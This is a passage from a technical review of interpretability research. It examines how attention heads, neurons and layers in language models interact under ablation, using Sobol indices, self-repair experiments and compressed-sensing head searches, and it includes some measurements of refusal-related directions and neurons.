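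The other two pairs of months also had clearly organised interaction terms, but removing them had little effect on accuracy. A term can therefore be present in the activations without affecting the answer. The interaction order also depends on where researchers measure it, because the same network represents the problem mainly through a pair of months in its middle layers and through all three months in later layers.

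### Inputs and components

Low-order interactions between inputs do not imply low-order interactions between components, because the two are measured on different functions of the same network. An input study treats the output as a function of the prompt, with every component left on. An ablation study fixes the prompt and measures how the output depends on which components are ablated.

For example, suppose a network adds two inputs and passes the result through ten components in a row, each of which is necessary. With zᵢ = 1 if component i is kept and 0 if it is ablated, the output is

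(x₁ + x₂) × z₁ × z₂ × … × z₁₀

When every component is on, the output is additive in the inputs, so its mean dimension over the inputs is 1. If the inputs are instead fixed at values with a nonzero sum and each component is kept with probability 0.5, the output is proportional to a product of ten switches, and its mean dimension over masks is 5.0.

A network can also have interactions among its inputs but none among its components. Suppose ten components each multiply a different set of five inputs with mean zero, and the network adds up the results. The mean dimension over inputs is 5, because every term involves five inputs. But for a given prompt, removing one component changes the output by the same amount whether or not the others are present, so the mean dimension over components is 1.

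Researchers have to measure interactions between a network's components directly. Butler and colleagues did this by applying ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the model's accuracy on history questions as the output. Interactions between heads accounted for a much larger share of the variance in accuracy in the last layers than in the first.

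## Interactions among attention heads, neurons and layers

Several studies from 2026 ablate or otherwise change more than one component at once, or apply Sobol-style indices to a network's layers. Their results range from no detectable interactions to interactions that account for a large part of the variance. Much of that difference comes from their choice of masks and outputs.

### Self-repair

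In self-repair, other components compensate for an ablated one, as the backup heads of GPT-2 small do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers.

Erramilli measured how much of a contribution self-repair can hide from a single ablation. The experiment used the three primary name-copying heads, their eight backups and two negative heads. The negative heads push down names that earlier heads have already copied, so ablating them raises the logit difference. The experiment replaced each ablated head's output with its average for that type of prompt, and averaged the results over 128 pairs of names and eight forms of the prompt. The effect of removing the primary heads depended heavily on which other heads were already missing:

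| Heads already removed | Fall in logit difference when the primary heads go too |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| The eight backups | 1.38 |
| The two negative heads | 2.13 |

The negative heads mask more of the primary heads' contribution than the backup heads do. Removing the primary heads leaves less of the correct name to suppress, so the negative heads suppress it less, which offsets most of the loss. Self-repair can therefore occur without a spare copy of the missing part.

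A screening test based on single ablations would rank the primary heads below any independent group that contributes 0.5. An analyst who relied on effect heredity, testing only pairs with a large single effect, could also easily skip the pairing of primary and backup heads. On the original form of the prompt, removing the primary heads reduces performance by 0.46 and removing the backups reduces it by 0.35, but removing both reduces it by 1.87.

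### Interactions between groups of heads

Erramilli also measured the interaction between each pair of groups. Here a positive value means that removing both groups does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

| Groups | Replaced with average output | Replaced with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Primary and negative | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Primary and backup | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Backup and negative | 0.50 | 0.52 |

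The order was the same for all eight forms of the prompt and both kinds of ablation. A three-way interaction also remained, at 0.32 when ablation replaced outputs with their averages and 0.60 when it replaced them with zeros. The interaction of 0.32 is about as large as the effect of removing the primary heads from the intact network.

All three interactions in the table are positive, even though backup and suppression are different mechanisms. The sign of an interaction therefore rules out some explanations but does not identify the mechanism.

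These measurements also give Sobol indices for a small experiment in which each group is kept or removed as a whole. Suppose the backups always stay on, and the primary and negative groups are each kept with probability 0.5. The primary heads then account for 36% of the variance, the negative heads for 44% and their interaction for 20%. If each group is instead kept with probability 0.9, the shares are 5%, 89% and 6%, so the interaction is small but still larger than the main effect of the primary heads.

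### Predicting unseen masks

Removing whole groups tests only the extreme masks, which keep or remove each group entirely. Predicting the effect of other combinations, such as removing one primary head and three backups, requires a model fitted to many masks and tested on different ones.

Erramilli measured 240 masks of the same 13 heads, each averaged over 256 pairs of names. The additive model gave each group its own curve, relating the number of heads removed to the change in output. Further versions added terms for pairs of groups. The following scores are for masks left out of the fitting:

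| Model | R² on unseen masks |
|---|---|
| Additive | 0.752 |
| Additive, plus backup–negative term | 0.754 |
| Additive, plus primary–backup term | 0.774 |
| Additive, plus primary–negative term | 0.887 |
| Additive, plus all three terms | 0.907 |

One pair term removes more than half of the additive model's unexplained variance. The 9% still unexplained with all three terms could come from higher-order interactions, differences between heads in the same group, or errors in the fit. Differences between heads probably explain little of the additive model's failure, because an additive model with a separate effect for every head reached only 0.759.

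The primary–backup term adds 0.02, even though removing both groups completely does far more damage than expected from their separate effects. Erramilli explains that a strong interaction at one corner contributes little to average prediction if few masks come near that corner. Researchers studying average prediction could therefore dismiss backups that would rank near the top in a study of worst cases.

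The unexplained 25% is not a Sobol share, because the heads were not masked independently. The design deliberately included many masks that removed at least two primary heads, but fewer than 3% of masks would do so if each head were kept independently with probability 0.9. The other 131 heads of GPT-2 small stayed on throughout, and all the prompts had the same form, so the scores don't measure interactions with those heads or interactions on prompts of other forms.

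### A case where pair terms add nothing

Erramilli repeated the procedure on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger chat model, and got the opposite result. The output was the log probability of four typical openings of a refusal minus that of four typical openings of a compliant answer. The interventions pushed the model's internal state along eight directions, rather than ablating parts of the model. Each direction was in a different layer and separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

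The additive model had 20 parameters and reached an R² of 0.983 on 128 new interventions and 224 new prompts. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of layers raised R² only to 0.984, and the typical error did not fall. The 95% interval for the improvement in error ran from −3.6% to 5.7%, so a modest benefit from pair terms remains possible.

The effects in the Qwen experiment may have been nearly additive because the interventions were small, since any smooth function is nearly additive over a small enough range. The reported errors and R² imply that the responses had a standard deviation of about 0.036. If the responses were measured in log probability, a typical intervention changed the odds of refusing by about 4%. In the GPT-2 experiment, by contrast, removing heads changed the logit difference by up to 2 units. The Qwen result therefore does not show that removing whole layers would also have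 additive effects.

The measured interactions also depend on which components are chosen. Erramilli tested this on transformers compiled from known programs, one of which detects the letter A followed by B. For this program, an additive model predicted the output perfectly when the components included the finished detector, but explained about half of the variance when they included only the separate signals for "previous letter is A" and "current letter is B". Adding pair terms restored perfect prediction. The effects of eight directions in eight layers could likewise be additive even if the heads and neurons that produce those directions interact.

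### Sobol indices for whole layers

Guo and colleagues make the most direct use of Jansen's formula in networks with Interchange-Sobol, a method that swaps layer outputs between prompts. They tested 500 prompts and replaced each layer's output only at the last token. They took the replacement from a donor prompt picked at random from the original prompt's ten nearest neighbours, judged by the logit difference and by how strongly each layer contributes to it.

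A simple case shows what the two scores measure. Suppose a layer just adds a number to the logit difference, and across prompts this number has mean m and variance v. If the donor is independent of the original prompt, the scores are:

| Replacement | Mean squared change | Half of it, divided by output variance |
|---|---|---|
| Output from another prompt | 2v | v / Var(Y) |
| Average output | v | v / 2Var(Y) |
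| Zero | v + m² | (v + m²) / 2Var(Y) |

Only the first row gives a Sobol index. The zeroing score mixes the layer's variation with the square of its average contribution, m, so a large m can push the score above 1 without any unrealistic state or interaction. If a layer adds exactly 5 on every prompt and the output variance is 4, its zeroing score is 3.1, although it explains none of the variance.

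For such a layer, the swap score is at most twice the zeroing score. Guo and colleagues derive the same limit in a more general model, apart from error terms. For the first MLP layer, they report ratios of 2.31 in GPT-2 small and 5.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sampling error could explain why the first ratio exceeds two, because the swap score of 0.18 has an interval from 0.13 to 0.24. The second ratio is harder to explain that way, and suggests that the effect of the layer's content depends on the rest of the prompt. That would be an interaction, but the ratio does not show what the layer interacts with.

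Guo and colleagues also replace the layer's output with its average, and take the higher swap score as evidence for their interpretation that the layer carries content. This evidence is weak because, as the table shows, the swap score is twice the average-replacement score for any additive layer whose contribution varies.

Their main contrast, in which the first MLP layer ranks first by swapping but ninth by zeroing, also needs careful interpretation. According to an appendix, the zeroing rank is based on the average fall in the logit difference. Rises and falls cancel in that average, as they do in Morris's μ, but not in a mean square. Elsewhere, the appendix states that the layer ranks first by both swapping and zeroing. The gap between first and ninth may therefore come mostly from averaging signed changes rather than from the choice of replacement.

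### The error bound and the above-one flag

Jansen's formula changes one input and holds the others fixed, but when one layer's output is swapped in a network, the layers after it recalculate theirs. When Guo and colleagues held the late layers at their original outputs, the mean squared change from swapping the first MLP layer fell by 82%. Most of that layer's score therefore comes from the response of later layers. The score is a sensible measure of the layer's causal effect, but it differs from the Sobol index of a function that takes every layer's output as an input.

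Guo and colleagues bound the difference between their score and an ideal index, for which every layer's output would be drawn independently:

|score − ideal index| ≤ (16Bε_int + 3ε_dep) / v₀

B is the largest possible size of the output, and v₀ is a lower limit on its variance in the ideal experiment. ε_int measures how far the swap is from a clean replacement of one layer, and ε_dep measures the effect of dependence between layers. Matching prompts more closely reduces ε_int but not ε_dep.

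The bound is loose. If the logit difference never exceeds 10 in size and its variance is 4, guaranteeing the index to within 0.1 would require ε_int below 0.0025 logits, even with ε_dep = 0. Guo and colleagues confirm the bound on a small simulated network where they can calculate both errors. For real models, they rely on flagging any score above 1.

The flag marked 3 of 72 layer scores in GPT-2 small, all in the first attention or MLP layer. One of the three was clearly a breakdown, since swapping the first MLP layer in a copying task moved the right word from first place to 3,408th. On factual recall, the flag never fired for the two layers tested with different donors, even with random donors. The first MLP layer scored 0.167 with random donors and 0.152 with matched ones. Either random donors are harmless in this task or the flag fails to detect the harm they do.

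Each run changes only one layer, so the method does not isolate any interaction between layers. In principle, a total effect includes interactions, but the method provides no main effect to subtract from it. Guo and colleagues come closest in an experiment on what a single layer's output contains. They chose donors that shared the subject of the original prompt, its relation (such as "is a citizen of"), or neither. For the first MLP layer, the scores were 0.172 when only the relation changed, 0.081 when only the subject changed and 0.214 when both did. The first two add up to 0.039 more than the third, so the interaction between subject and relation makes up at most about 18% of the layer's score. This estimate is rough, because each figure comes from only 141 pairs of prompts, and it concerns two parts of a prompt rather than two parts of the network.

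### Searching a thousand heads with a hundred masks

Large models have too many heads for most experiments on groups of heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, look only for the few heads that a task depends on most. They set random groups of heads to zero, measure the language model's accuracy on the task, and fit an additive model with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Compressed sensing finds the few large values among many unknowns, using fewer measurements than there are unknowns.

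The experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, used 100 masks that each removed about 20 heads. Removing the five heads identified for school mathematics lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on average, from 78.5%, while scores on general benchmarks fell by about 1 point. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

The method assumes that the effects of the important heads roughly add up, and it treats interactions as noise. A comparison with two slower searches hints at interactions. One search ablates each head alone and selects the five whose removal does the most damage. The other removes the most damaging head, retests the remaining heads without it, and repeats until it has selected five. If the effects were purely additive and measured without noise, both searches would choose the same heads.

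| Task | Fall in score: single ablations | Step-by-step search | Random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| Evaluations | 1,024 | 5,120 | 100–200 |

The step-by-step search did more damage on all four tasks. This is consistent with self-repair, in which removing one head can reveal the importance of another. Noise could also explain the result, because accuracy on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, enough to change which heads rank highest.

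Random masks that each remove only 2% of the heads can hardly detect redundancy, because any given pair is removed together in one mask out of 2,500. In 100 masks, a particular pair of redundant heads has only about a 4% chance of being removed together even once. Each head is removed in only about two of those masks, which helps to explain why the results are unstable. With 100 masks, a third of the top five heads matched the top five from single ablations, and with 300 masks about half did.

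Bair and colleagues tested the chosen heads on full benchmarks and confirmed that the heads matter, but they did not report how well the additive model predicts new masks. They also compared their method with ProxySPEX, which recovers interactions as Fourier terms. ProxySPEX used 500 evaluations on 96 heads, while their method used 300 on all 1,024. Removing the heads chosen by either method did about the same damage, so interactions were not needed to find heads worth removing. The comparison does not show whether interactions are needed to predict the effect of other combinations, and ProxySPEX had a tenth of the evaluations that its developers had used.

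### Pairs of neurons

A model has many more neurons than heads, so an additive ranking is even more tempting. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) rank MLP neurons by how much each contributes to refusing a harmful request. The output is the average logit of words that typically open a refusal, minus the average logit of words that open a compliant answer. To check whether the contributions are additive, they ablated all 105 pairs of the 15 highest-ranked neurons in each of four models. For each pair, they divided the size of the interaction by the size of the joint effect.

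In Qwen3-4B, this ratio averaged about 2% for pairs with at least one strong neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 6% for neurons in the same layer and 26% for neurons in different layers. In the other two models, the effects of single neurons were too small to measure reliably, so the test was inconclusive for them.

Two neurons in the same layer can interact in their effects on the final answer, because the rest of the network computes a nonlinear function of the layer's output. The 6% in Llama-3.1-8B is a small departure from additivity. Liu and colleagues argue that such neurons cannot interact, because each responds to the same input whether or not the other is present, but this argument covers only the layer's output.

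Even a 2% interaction per pair can matter in a large group. Suppose 50 neurons each have an effect of 1, and each pair has an interaction of 0.04, which is 2% of a joint effect of 2. If the interactions of all 1,225 pairs have the same sign, they add up to 49, almost as much as the 50 single effects combined. If the signs are random, the total is typically only about 1.4.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the interactions point in the same direction. For each of 16 prompts, they added up the pair interactions and compared the sum with the part of the output change that single neurons did not explain. The correlation across prompts was 0.20 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.18 in Qwen3-4B. They conclude that the interactions are noisy rather than coherent.

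This test does not show that the interactions are small. Large interactions with opposite signs would cancel in the sum, but their squares would add up in a Sobol index. An interaction of the same size on every prompt would not affect the correlation. The evidence for incoherence is also weak, because a correlation of 0.2 across 16 prompts is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.6. The best evidence that interactions are small is the 2% figure from the first test, which covers strong neurons in one model. An additive formula selected those neurons, so any that act mainly in combination are probably missing.

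### Using the weights to choose pairs

Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 masks, so it would help to know where to look. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculates from the weights alone how well the directions that one component writes to the residual stream match those that a later component reads. The score for a writer with matrix W and a reader with matrix R is

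C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where the bars denote the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the directions are unrelated, C² averages exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs are far from this chance level, some matching strongly and others avoiding each other. Calculating all the scores for GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds.

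The scores also sort the heads into communities. One community contains all five induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating the whole community removes 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from its context. This shows that the group matters, but the size of the interaction depends on how this joint effect compares with the effects of ablating each head separately. The heads would be additive if the five separate losses added up to about 95%, and largely redundant if each loss were close to zero.

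A strong match between two heads shows that one could influence the other, but not that it does so on a given prompt. Heads with a weak match can still interact. For example, two heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output, but they can back each other up if either one's output is enough for later layers. Some of the primary and backup heads in the name-copying task are in the same layer. Wang's scores can therefore suggest pairs to test, but excluding every low-scoring pair would miss some redundant heads.

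### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | What changes in a run | Output | Tested on unseen masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of GPT-2 small | one layer | logit difference | no |
| Name-copying heads of GPT-2 small | up to 13 chosen heads | logit difference | yes, additive R² of 0.75 |
| Refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B | small pushes in up to 8 layers | log-probability difference | yes, additive R² of 0.98 |
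| Mathematics heads of Llama-3.1-8B | about 20 random heads of 1,024 | accuracy | no |
| Refusal neurons in four models | one or two top-ranked neurons | logit difference | no |
| Induction heads | a whole community | copying ability | no |

The choice of output scale alone can turn a partly additive effect into a pure interaction. Suppose GPT-2 small gives the right name a lead of 1.5 logits, as in an example from Erramilli. Removing the primary heads reduces the lead to 1.04, and removing the backups reduces it to 1.15, so the answer is still right in both cases. Removing both puts the right name behind by 0.37. The interaction is 57% of the joint effect when measured in logits, but 100% when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because removing either group alone doesn't change the score. The mathematics search measured accuracy, so its interactions could differ considerably from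 those measured in logits.

Only Erramilli's two experiments include predictions for unseen interventions, and in both, the test interventions resembled those used for fitting. Shah and colleagues found that additive models can do worse on other kinds of masks, so the 0.75 and 0.98 may not hold for other sets of interventions.

No study in the table reports main and total effects for the same components under independent masks, so none gives a mean dimension over components. A researcher could calculate it exactly for the 13 name-copying heads, which have 8,192 possible masks, 34 times as many as Erramilli used. Running every mask would take less than three hours at the speed of the earlier ten-head experiment. The results would give every Sobol index for these heads at any retention probability, without further runs.
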